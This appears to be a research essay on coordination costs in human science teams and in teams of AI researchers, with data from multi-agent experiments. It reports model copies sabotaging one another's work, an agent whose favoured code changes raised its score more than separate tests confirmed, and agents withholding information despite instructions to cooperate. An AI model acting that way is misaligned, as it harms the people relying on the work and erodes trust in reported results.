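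The estimate of 1/√n also assumes that scientists judge collaborations correctly. Cummings cites research that found members of other kinds of teams were poor at predicting what would happen if their team grew. If scientists make the same mistake, some of the oversized teams at MIT may have formed because scientists were too optimistic about working together, instead of because credit was generous.

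### Teams in different cities

Distance makes communication harder without adding anyone to the team, so studies of remote work come closer to isolating the effect of coordination costs. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) examined 20.1 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4.1 million patents from 1976 to 2020. D was positive for 28% of papers by teams in the same city and 22% of papers by teams more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents, the shares were 67% and 55%.

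Most of the gap disappeared when Lin and colleagues compared similar teams. They adjusted for field, period, team size, experience, the range of members' knowledge and how well members knew one another, and they compared papers by the same author. With these controls, 20.4% of onsite teams' papers and 19.5% of remote teams' papers had a positive D. For patents, the figures were 58.2% and 56.5%.

These results rely on D, so they share its problems, although the researchers also checked them against papers that introduced new scientific concepts. If the results are right, working in different cities changes whether a paper is disruptive for fewer than one paper in a hundred. Onsite teams also have coordination costs, which this comparison can't measure. Still, if coordination had a large effect on disruption, the difference between onsite and remote teams should be clearer.

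Remote work had a larger effect on who does what. Lin and colleagues examined 89,575 statements in which researchers reported what they had contributed to papers in four journals. When the same scientists moved from onsite to remote projects, the share who helped to conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%, while the share who performed experiments hardly changed (42% and 43%). Remote teams also made less use of the ideas of little-known members. Two remote authors with similar citation counts conceived the research together 33% of the time, compared with 23% when one had ten thousand times as many citations as the other. In onsite teams, the citation gap had almost no effect.

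This part of the study does not depend on D. The researchers' explanation is that half-formed ideas are hard to put into words, and so hard to share at a distance, while technical tasks are easier to describe and hand over. That would be a coordination cost in the strict sense. But some teams may recruit a distant colleague just to run a particular test, without expecting them to help conceive the project.

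Other studies have used changes in location that the researchers did not choose. Furman and Gaule describe how a Paris university moved its departments around between 1997 and 2011 to remove asbestos from its buildings. When a move brought researchers from different fields close together, they collaborated more and produced more breakthrough ideas. In another study, two electrical engineering departments became about 40% more likely to publish together after both joined BITNET, an early computer network. These are stronger tests of cause and effect, but they mainly measure whether people start working together, rather than whether existing teams run with less friction.

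### Flat and hierarchical teams

Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, found that hierarchical teams are less original than flat ones of the same size. If lost time made large teams less original, hierarchical teams should be more original, because hierarchy reduces the number of links. The study used the same 89,575 statements to identify leaders, defined as authors who did work such as conceiving, designing, supervising or writing. The *lead ratio* is the number of leaders divided by the number of authors, so a paper with ten authors and one leader has a ratio of 0.1.

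Xu and colleagues then trained a model to estimate the ratio for 16.4 million papers without such statements. Its estimates correlated at 0.66 with the reported ratios. Teams with higher ratios were more likely to combine unusual topics and did less to develop existing ideas. These patterns held when the researchers adjusted for team size and compared papers by the same person. Papers by hierarchical teams received more citations in the first ten years, but papers by flat teams received more after twenty.

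The result for developmental work relies on D, while the results for unusual topics and citations do not. Leaders also published more papers in hierarchical teams than in flat ones, and the reverse was true for supporting members.

One possible explanation is that ideas get lost on the way up a hierarchy, or that supporting members never get a chance to offer them. Either would be a coordination cost, but one caused by too little communication. The lead ratio does not measure communication, however, because a person who only collects data may speak to the leader every day. Another possible explanation is that some projects are routine. Such a project may need one person to plan it and nine to carry it out, and its results would be unsurprising under any structure. Xu and colleagues say the causes remain unclear.

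*Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021) also associates flat teams with greater impact, using differences in career length as a sign of unequal power. It cites earlier research in which hierarchy worked well for stable, predictable tasks and flat structures worked better for complex, changing ones. That fits the case for modular division, since instructions are easier to pass down a hierarchy when the plan rarely changes.

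Xu and colleagues also report that hierarchical teams, which they define as those with a lead ratio below 0.5, rose from 50% of teams in 1950 to 70% in 2015. The cut-off exaggerates the change in how teams work. A team of two with one leader has a ratio of exactly 0.5, so it can't count as hierarchical. The share would therefore have risen as larger teams replaced pairs, even if teams of any given size were still run the same way. *Not Just Large* (2026), a study of teams in East Asia, uses the same cut-off but acknowledges that no threshold is widely established.

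### Why large teams might be less disruptive

If large teams turn out to be less disruptive, lost time is a poor explanation. A team of ten in the model loses 18% of its time to coordination, or about a day a week. In the 2019 study, ten-author papers were about a sixth as likely as solo papers to be among the most disruptive 5%. Losing that time would delay a paper, but it is hard to see why it would make later authors more likely to cite the paper's references.

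Coordination could matter more by influencing which ideas a team accepts. Steve Kozlowski, an organizational psychologist, told The Conversation that a small, committed group is more likely to reach a breakthrough because a very large group can't really coordinate. James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 study, blamed consensus, because what a large group has in common is usually "yesterday's hits".

A simple vote shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each scientist independently has a 30% chance of finding a particular unusual idea promising. A solo author would pursue it 30% of the time, but a team of ten that required a majority would pursue it only about 5% of the time, even if nobody wasted time or acted selfishly. The result is sensitive to the individual chance, and if that were 40%, the team would pursue the idea 17% of the time. The vote would also reject many bad ideas, so the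 team may be right to be cautious.

Marschak and Radner's theory does not cover this case, because it assumes that members share beliefs as well as interests. Needing consensus can still restrict any group whose members judge ideas differently. A leader who can overrule the others removes that restriction, so hierarchical teams should be more disruptive than flat ones. Xu and colleagues found that they were less disruptive. Consensus therefore cannot be the main explanation, unless the leaders of those teams were unusually cautious or chose more routine projects.

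Attitudes to risk depend more on people's circumstances. John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, told The Conversation that small teams take more chances because they have less money and fewer careers at stake. The 2019 study's main explanation is similar.

Fear for one's career is specific to people and the institutions that employ them. Caution about a large budget is more general, because anyone who pays for an expensive project loses more when it fails. Stronger incentives could make researchers even more cautious. In *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, Rasmusen (1987) showed that Holmstrom's remedy for free riding does not generally work when team members dislike risk. He also analysed a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when the result is poor. Such a contract can get people to work hard, but it would also give scientists a strong reason to avoid projects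 that usually fail.

Shared credit is another problem specific to people with careers, but it explains low effort better than cautious research. If ten authors divide the credit equally, each gets a tenth whether the result is a breakthrough or routine, so a breakthrough still earns each author more credit by the same proportion. Sharing credit would favour safe work if the best-known author received most of the praise for a breakthrough while everyone received a publication from a routine paper. Furman and Gaule describe the first half of that pattern, in which readers undervalue a junior scientist's equal contribution to work with a senior colleague.

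Finally, large teams may work on ideas at a later stage. Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute told The Conversation that an unconventional idea may begin with a few people and attract more money and scientists if it survives early tests. In that case, the idea's progress would determine the team's size, and size would have no effect on how disruptive the work is. The first detection of gravitational waves involved more than a thousand authors, and a smaller team could not have built the detectors. Evans called it possibly the most conservative experiment in history, because it tested a prediction that Albert Einstein had made a century earlier. Even with perfect communication, the team would still have been testing an old prediction.

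## Why copied or unified AI researchers might avoid coordination costs

Some coordination costs come from the way people learn and communicate. A scientist has to put what she knows into words to share it, and a new colleague may need years of training to follow her. A company can duplicate a skilled AI researcher by copying its files. The fourth premise relies on this difference. It is convincing about the time people spend training newcomers and passing on information, but less so about dividing up work and checking results, where identical researchers may do worse than people.

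### Copying, merging and averaging

Patel's 2025 essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*, makes the boldest case, arguing that forecasters think too much about how clever one AI might be and too little about what many AIs could do together because they are digital. A company could train one AI to expert level in every relevant field and spread the cost over thousands of copies. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and put it on a thousand projects. Human organizations can't copy a team this way, and when a successful laboratory breaks up, its way of working is usually lost.

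Patel imagines a central AI that collects what the copies learn. It could do this through written summaries, internal representations, or direct changes to its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Internal representations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, and they can carry more detail than the words it writes. Patel therefore expects exact copies to exchange them with almost no misunderstanding.

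A footnote in the essay notes that AI firms may still want their workers to send short messages, because putting something into words forces a writer to work out what matters. The essay reports no test of merging or of exchanging internal representations, and Patel was only 25% confident in the picture.

One kind of merging already works, as the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton explained in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023). Thousands of identical AIs can each learn from different data and pool what they learn. According to CEOInterviews' interview transcript *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, each copy calculates how it would change its weights to learn from its own data, and then every copy applies the average of these changes. If three copies calculate changes of +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1 to a weight, all three change it by +0.1 and remain identical.

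Copies of a model with a trillion weights exchange about a trillion bits. Hinton contrasts this with education, which he calls slow and painful. According to an account of his views from Claremont McKenna College, this sharing is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

Developers already train large models on many processors in roughly this way. But averaging better explains how copies get the same training than how they would keep up with one another's research. An agent's weights usually stay fixed while it works, and its findings are stored only as text in its working memory or in files. Averaging is also better suited to patterns that many copies have seen than to one copy's discovery. If one copy in a thousand finds that a chemical has gone bad, its proposed change makes up only a thousandth of the average, so a one-line message to the others would be more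 useful.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the problems that arise when members of a human group want different things. He also thought that a closely integrated group might eventually amount to a single mind, so there may be no sharp line between copied and unified AI researchers. Bostrom used the term "collective superintelligence" for a large group of lesser minds whose overall performance far exceeds that of any existing system. He expected such a group to do best on problems that divide into parts which members can solve and check separately. Human teams also have the lowest coordination costs on those problems.

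### The costs one by one

Copying affects some costs much more than others.

| Cost | Copied AI researchers | Unified AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Training newcomers | Mostly removed | Removed, because nobody joins |
| Credit and careers | Removed, unless training brings them back | Removed |
| Conflicting goals | Reduced, if their instructions agree | Removed, if it keeps to one plan |
| Passing information | Reduced | Reduced further |
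| Dividing work | Left, and possibly worse | Reduced |
| Combining results | Reduced | Reduced further |
| Checking results | Left, and possibly worse | Left, and possibly worse |

Copying helps most with adding newcomers, whose training is part of the reason for Brooks's law. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organization Epoch AI, notes that new copies can start with the same weights and working memory as existing ones, without years of education. A company could copy an agent halfway through a project, and the new copy would need no briefing, but it would also inherit any wrong conclusion the first agent had reached.

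Credit, careers and conflicting goals cause incentive costs, which are separate from coordination costs. Copied AI researchers have no careers to protect, and Trammell adds that they will presumably not leave a laboratory to start a competitor, but avoiding incentive costs would not be evidence that they also avoid coordination costs. Developers could bring back some of the incentive costs by rewarding each agent for its own results during training, which might teach agents to keep useful findings to themselves.

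Copies of a model may not share a goal, because they may have different instructions. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a model received incompatible instructions for rewriting the same program. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to interfere with one another's work. Some models usually ended the conflict with a truce, so better judgement can limit the damage. But two research agents that share a budget and prefer different methods could get into a similar conflict. Patel expects a worse conflict of interest between a firm's AI managers and its human shareholders, who would understand very little of what the firm was doing.

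Even with a common goal, copies have to tell one another what they find. In the earlier example of two pilot studies, the researchers were left with 6.5 after subtracting 1 for a meeting. If two copies had to subtract only 0.1 for comparing results, they would be left with 7.4, and a unified researcher that had run both pilots would get the full 7.5.

Dividing work may be harder for copies than for people. In a human team, the statistician does the statistics and the chemist does the chemistry. Copies with identical skills can't divide work by specialty, so somebody has to assign the tasks or the copies have to negotiate. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a shared software project, 18 of them each created a separate line of work and gave it the same name.

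A unified researcher could avoid accidental duplication by assigning each experiment only once. But it would still have to revise the plan whenever a result changed what the remaining experiments should test.

Copies should find it easier to combine results, because they can use the same file formats and conventions from the start. Checking those results may not be easier, because one copy may miss another's mistakes.

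### Cheaper communication and limited attention

In the earlier model, a team in which everyone talked to everyone did best with about 25 members if each link took 2% of each member's time. Suppose AI cuts this to 0.2%, or about five minutes per colleague in a 40-hour week (*c* = 0.002).

| Number of copies | Time each spends on links | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.8% | 23.8 |
| 51 | 10% | 45.9 |
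| 100 | 19.8% | 80.2 |
| 250 | 49.8% | 125.5 |
| 400 | 79.8% | 80.8 |
| 501 | 100% | 0 |

The best team size rises to about 250, and the highest output is also about ten times what people achieved. There is still a limit, though, because a million copies would be the best size only if each spent less than a tenth of a second a week on each of the others.

Reducing the time each link takes would matter much less in a hierarchy. The 125 people in groups of five lost only about 10% of their time to links, and copies arranged the same way would lose about 1%.

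The larger benefit might be a flatter organization. Fifty-one copies could all talk to one another using 10% of their time, the same share six people would need. Information would then pass through fewer leaders, so less of it would be lost.

Communication between copies will probably always take some work, because a message is useful only if the recipient processes it. Anthropic thinks that passing on context takes an agent about as much work as acting on it. Memory is also limited. According to *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), recent models could consider roughly 200,000 to a million tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word) at once. If each of a thousand copies posted a thousand-token summary, the summaries would fill the largest of these memories, leaving no room for the task. The group would have to process a billion tokens for every copy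 to read every summary once.

Larger memories would raise this limit, but doubling the number of copies would still quadruple the total reading. A unified researcher would have a similar problem. It might hold every result in its shared memory, but it could not consider all of them at every step, so it would need a way to select the relevant ones.

### Local knowledge and central plans

A unified researcher resembles the central planner that the economist Friedrich Hayek criticized in 1945. Hayek argued that no planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among many people and much of it is hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this objection by turning local know-how into data that can be shared and by letting a central decision-maker process more of it. Coordinating through a centre also requires far fewer links than having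 managers all deal directly with one another.

Their model compares a firm whose headquarters owns everything with one whose managers each own their local unit. If the units are alike, central ownership is certain to produce more when

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

Here *N* is the number of units and *K* is the number whose information headquarters can process. Coordination raises the value of extra effort by a factor of λ, and α is the share of the effort's value before coordination that a manager could produce without headquarters.

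Suppose a firm has 100 units and α is 0.2. If headquarters can process information from only 25 of them, coordination has to make extra effort 4.8 times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters process information from all 100, a factor of 1.2 is enough.

The case for local control in this model is largely that managers who own their units have more incentive to put effort into learning local conditions. AI researchers with no interests of their own would not need this incentive, so the case for a central plan could be even stronger for them than for a human firm. AI researchers also do much of their work on computers, where a complete record of code and results already exists, though knowledge of how an unpredictable instrument behaves would be harder to collect.

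Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mainly from retailing. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and what to bake. Research is less predictable than retailing, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that local decisions may work better during periods of innovation or uncertainty, when a quick response to local information is valuable. Much of research fits that description, so their argument supports central control more strongly for routine experiments than for the search for new ideas.

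They also consider an economy in which AI makes every decision. Some decisions would remain local because signals take time to travel. For example, a rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth. Such delays would rarely matter to a laboratory whose experiments last hours. A more relevant limit is that no plan can anticipate everything, so an agent that gets a surprising result may need authority to change course.

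### Copies that make the same mistakes

Trammell suggests that an Einstein and a Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have. Albert Einstein doubted that the theory was complete, and Niels Bohr defended it. A hundred Einsteins would have had very little trouble understanding one another, but they might all have had the same doubts. Trammell says copies of current models have highly correlated biases, and calls their lack of diversity a severe limitation.

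Correlated errors make checking less useful. Suppose two reviewers each accept a share *p* of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The share that both accept is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two reviewers each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, only 1% of false claims get past both. If their errors are identical, 10% get past both, and the second reviewer adds nothing. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% get past both, so the second reviewer still catches more than half of the first one's errors.

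In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models on true and false claims. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families.

But the lower correlation barely helped. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The models' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from different families. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a study in which nine leading AI judges provided only about as much independent information as two.

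Other studies have found that even models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, which suggests that improving accuracy may not solve the problem. But people also tend to choose the most tempting wrong answer, so random choice is a low baseline.

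*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of three AI models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It cites earlier research that found typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The human forecasters probably answered different questions, but the gap is large.

Voting does not remove errors that most models share. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

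Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, a few mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern. If the models' answers to these problems were really all wrong, no method of choosing among them would have helped.

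These studies compared different models, so copies of one model would probably share even more errors. Chen found slightly higher correlations within a company's family of models than between families (0.53 compared with 0.46 on one mixture of tests). Copies can still correct one another's random errors, because the same model does not always give the same answer, but they are less likely to correct a misconception that comes from their training.

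### Copies that have the same ideas

Similar judgement could lead a team to pursue unusual ideas more often, while research as a whole explores fewer ideas. In the earlier example of a majority vote, ten scientists pursued an unusual idea about 5% of the time. Ten copies that always agreed would pursue it 30% of the time, as one scientist would. But if the ten scientists worked separately, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of them pursued the idea, compared with 30% for ten copies working separately.

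Anthropic saw this kind of convergence when it asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. More than half built either a program that renders realistic images or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those working on similar projects ran into similar failures. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different information and come from different developers.

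Using models from different developers may not add much diversity. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models open-ended questions and collected 50 answers per question from each. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight different models on average. If each model had given its own distinctive answers, all 50 would have come from a single model.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, challenged that study's conclusions. In the study's best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time and supposedly gave two groups of answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, but the rest made many other comparisons. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested. The original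 study had no human answers for comparison, so it could not show that models are less varied than people. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim to have settled whether they are.

The evidence from research tasks is more relevant. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that repeatedly edited a program for training or prompting an AI model and kept the changes that raised a score. Over 500 rounds, the number of different kinds of change it was making fell by 50 to 70%, although it kept editing different lines of code. By round 300, the score had improved at least twice as much as results on separate tests, so many of the favoured changes were less useful than they appeared. This makes the narrowing harder to justify as a reasonable focus on the changes that work best.

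The study followed one agent over time rather than many copies working at once, and it had no human comparison. It does show that a steady output of new code can hide a decline in new ideas. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, points to a related problem with judging ideas one at a time. A thousand proposals might each look new compared with the existing literature and still follow only a few templates.

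Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found much more variety. They ran two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, 20 times each on whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. No run had memory of the others. On the study's measures, Codex matched the human teams' variety of methods and Claude Code exceeded it. Claude Code tried about 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of the human teams.

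This is good evidence that copies do not always converge, though the number of models tried partly reflects effort. However, Codex used the same standard regression method in 95% of its runs. A shared instruction could also mislead every copy. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that concluded in its favor rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates hardly changed.

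### Making copies differ

Developers may be able to make AI researchers less alike. Trammell expects that further training could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones, because artificial neural networks are easier to change than brains. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that diverse groups of AIs would get the benefits of disagreement without the personal tensions, and without much of the other friction, that make diverse human teams hard to run.

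One example is research on the cause of stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and most researchers came to blame excess acid. A few continued to study bacteria and turned out to be right. If a hundred copies of one researcher had all found the 1954 study convincing, they might have abandoned the correct explanation completely.

The simplest way to keep copies from settling on similar ideas is to give them different instructions. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of a model worked on one research problem. When all nine had the same starting point, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress than when each was given a different vague suggestion of where to start. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more varied. He and colleagues reduced the narrowing in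 their experiment by 69% with a method that favoured neglected kinds of change, rejected near-repeats and undid changes that failed a separate test.

Copies of a model that are instructed to look for different things may still be unable to notice the same errors. Singer and Garzino Demo point out that a model acting as its own critic has the same gaps in its training as the model it criticizes, so they also recommend using models with different training data and designs. This may not help much, since Gorbett and colleagues found that switching to another family of models did little to reduce the false claims that both models accepted.

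Deeper differences could also bring back some of the coordination costs that copying removes. Hinton's averaging requires copies with matching weights, and Patel's exchange of internal representations is simplest between exact copies. Kim and colleagues cite research on translating representations between different models, so this obstacle may not be permanent, but translation could lose information. Cummings found that human groups covering more disciplines get less from each additional member. Singer and Garzino Demo expect the equivalent cost for AI to be manageable and often negligible, but they do not measure it.

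A unified researcher would have to create variety deliberately. Human science gets some variety without planning it, because researchers disagree and nobody can force a consensus. A unified researcher could reserve part of its budget for ideas it considers unlikely to work, as a funding agency might, but it would still use one set of judgements to choose among them.

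## How well AI agents coordinate in experiments

Nearly all experiments in which several AI agents share a task use copies of one model that exchange written messages, so they test copied AI researchers rather than a unified one. The single agent used for comparison is closer to a unified researcher because it has one plan and one memory, but it takes one step at a time, while a unified researcher would direct many pieces of work at once. Most of the models date from 2024 or 2025, and most of the tasks are shorter and better defined than research.

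### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

A team of agents can beat one agent simply by doing more computing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, removed that advantage by giving teams and single agents the same total budget, about 4,800 tokens per attempt. They tested nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks. Prompts and tools stayed the same, and only the arrangement of the agents changed:

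- A single agent does everything.
- Independent agents work without communicating, and the system joins their answers together without checking them.
- In a centralized team, a coordinator hands out the work, reviews the results and combines them.
- In a decentralized team, every agent discusses the task with every other agent.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its members can also talk to one another.

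The table shows how often a single agent succeeded and how much that success rate changed with two of the four kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent | Centralized team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 0% | −35% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3% | −15% |
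| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so an 81% gain in financial analysis means that success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. All four kinds of team did much better than a single agent at financial analysis but much worse at planning, where losses ranged from 39% for hybrid teams to 70% for independent agents. Across all tasks and teams, the average change was close to zero.

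Financial questions are easy to divide. One agent can read a company's official filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations, and a coordinator can then combine the findings. In the Minecraft tasks, however, later steps depend on earlier ones. To make a wall block, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the block. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages about these three steps.

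Coordination explains only part of the loss at planning. Independent agents exchanged no messages and lost the most, because each had only part of the budget and nobody checked their answers. Comparisons at equal budgets measure how efficiently a team uses computing power, but not how well it would do if every member had a full budget, which a company in a hurry might be willing to pay for.

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced, and are not failure rates. On average, independent agents failed at 63.0% of tasks and single agents at 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralized teams failed about as often as single agents, but the coordinator did catch some mistakes. Agents in centralized teams overlooked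 a fact they had already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents.

The most reliable predictor of whether a team would help was how well a single agent did. Once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents rarely improved the result. This held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in the software and command-line tests, but not at office tasks, where single agents succeeded 63% of the time and decentralized teams did slightly better. The 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a system, not a universal principle.

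*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) also found that models that do well alone often do worse when they have to collaborate, although letting the stronger agent start helped. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a similar result in programming, where two models working together did worse than one.

### When no agent has all the information

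In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested teams whose members had the same goal but different information. They divided the data for each of 30 computing problems equally among 2 to 100 copies of a model. Each copy saw only its own share but had to give the answer to the whole problem.

The problems required three patterns of communication. To find the largest number in a list, each agent can send the largest number in its part to one collector. To compute a running total, each agent mainly needs a result from its neighbour. To sort a list, any agent may need numbers from any other.

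Liu and colleagues compared each team with a single agent that had all the data. They defined the *relative coordination cost* as

1 − (team's success rate / single agent's success rate)

For example, a single agent solved 96.7% of the collecting problems and a pair solved 82.0%, a loss of 15% relative to the single agent. The table gives the losses for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025.

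| Number of agents | One collector | Neighbours | Everyone with everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 49% |
| 5 | 30% | 33% | 70% |
| 10 | 33% | 70% | 85% |
| 20 | 24% | 62% | 84% |
| 50 | 46% | 80% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 62% | 100% |

The total amount of data grew with the team, so the single agent's job became harder too. With enough data for 50 agents, it solved only about 30% of the problems. The teams of 50 did even worse, solving 18% of the collecting problems and none of those that involved everyone, although one hope for agent teams is that they can handle more information than fits in one agent's memory.

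The exact size of these losses is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The success rates behind the table average 62% for pairs, but the paper gives 34% elsewhere for the same model and team size. With the lower figures, the average loss would be about 61% for pairs and 83% for teams of 50, though the loss grows with team size either way.

The agents usually organized themselves sensibly. Without being told to, they sent their results to one collector when the problem called for it, and talked mostly to their neighbours when that was enough. They failed later. In 37% of the runs that Liu and colleagues examined, agents answered before they had enough information. One answered after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents. In 30% of the runs they ended up with different answers, and in 29% they had all the data but miscalculated. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

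The agents could already send as many messages as they liked, but they often failed to recognize when they had enough information or to combine it correctly, so faster or easier messaging would not have fixed the problem. Shared files did not fix it either. DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest of the three models, succeeded 40% of the time when agents broadcast messages to everyone and 32% when they communicated through shared files. Giving all parts of a unified researcher access to the same files would therefore not be enough to coordinate them.

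Requiring every agent to give the full answer makes the test harsher than most teamwork, in which one member can report the result. Liu and colleagues also left out closed models because of their cost, so they did not test the strongest models of the time.

### How many agents are worth adding

Communication grows faster than the team. In the equal-budget study, a single agent took an average of 7.2 turns to finish a task, counting every exchange by every agent. Decentralized teams took 26.1, centralized teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of turns taken by *n* agents:

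turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Doubling the size of a large team would therefore multiply the number of turns by about 3.3. The number of links would roughly quadruple if every agent communicated with every other, and double if each communicated only with a coordinator. The formula predicts 157 turns for a team of ten. But it combines very different kinds of small team, so it is a poor guide to how a team of a thousand would behave.

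Adding copies of a model to a discussion can improve the answer up to a point and then make it worse. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had one to eight copies of a 2024 model, either Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5, discuss exam questions in turn. Each copy saw everything the others had written, and after three rounds the first copy gave the final answer. As the group grew, accuracy generally rose to a peak and then fell with the larger versions of these models, but only fell with the smaller versions.

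A bigger group also produces a longer discussion, and models can lose track of long texts. To separate the effect of length from that of coordination, Li and colleagues added neutral filler to the shorter discussions until all were the same length. The larger Qwen2.5 model still did best with a mid-sized group. On abstract algebra, it answered 61% of questions correctly with two copies, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The researchers conclude that coordination caused the decline in larger groups.

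This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each subject had only 17 questions, which the group answered three times, so the three percentages correspond to 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. Neutral filler is also easier to ignore than a colleague's mistaken argument. But a system that let agents debate more freely showed a similar pattern with Llama 3.1, which somewhat supports the conclusion.

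Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested whether Brooks's law applies to agents. They had between 1 and 32 copies of Kimi K2 work on eight web applications. Token use per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and then rose, which the researchers take as a sign that about eight is the most efficient team size.

But tokens per agent are not a good measure of efficiency. Total token use rose with every increase in team size, and the experiment did not measure whether larger teams built better applications. Eight agents that use more tokens in total than one agent to build the same application are less efficient, even if each of them uses fewer.

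Performance in these studies peaked with far fewer agents than the 250 copies that did best in the earlier model with low communication overhead. One reason may be that the tasks were short. Briefing a colleague takes up a large share of a job that lasts a few minutes, but hardly any of a project that lasts a month. A long project could therefore probably benefit from more agents than these experiments suggest, at least where its parts are independent.

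### Agents that withhold information

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether copies of one model, which have no careers to protect, help one another when they lose nothing by doing so. In the experiment's game, ten copies each held some of 100 pieces of information and had two tasks to complete, each of which needed four pieces. On its turn, an agent could ask others for information, send information and submit finished tasks, all without limit. It kept a copy of whatever it sent. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and to maximize the group's total revenue.

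A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by always asking, sharing and submitting. The models completed between 6% and 79% of that total.

A low score could mean that agents refused to share or that they played badly. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program sent all the requests, so a low score meant that agents did not share. In the other, a program answered every request truthfully, so a low score meant that agents did not ask for what they needed or did not submit finished work.

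| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

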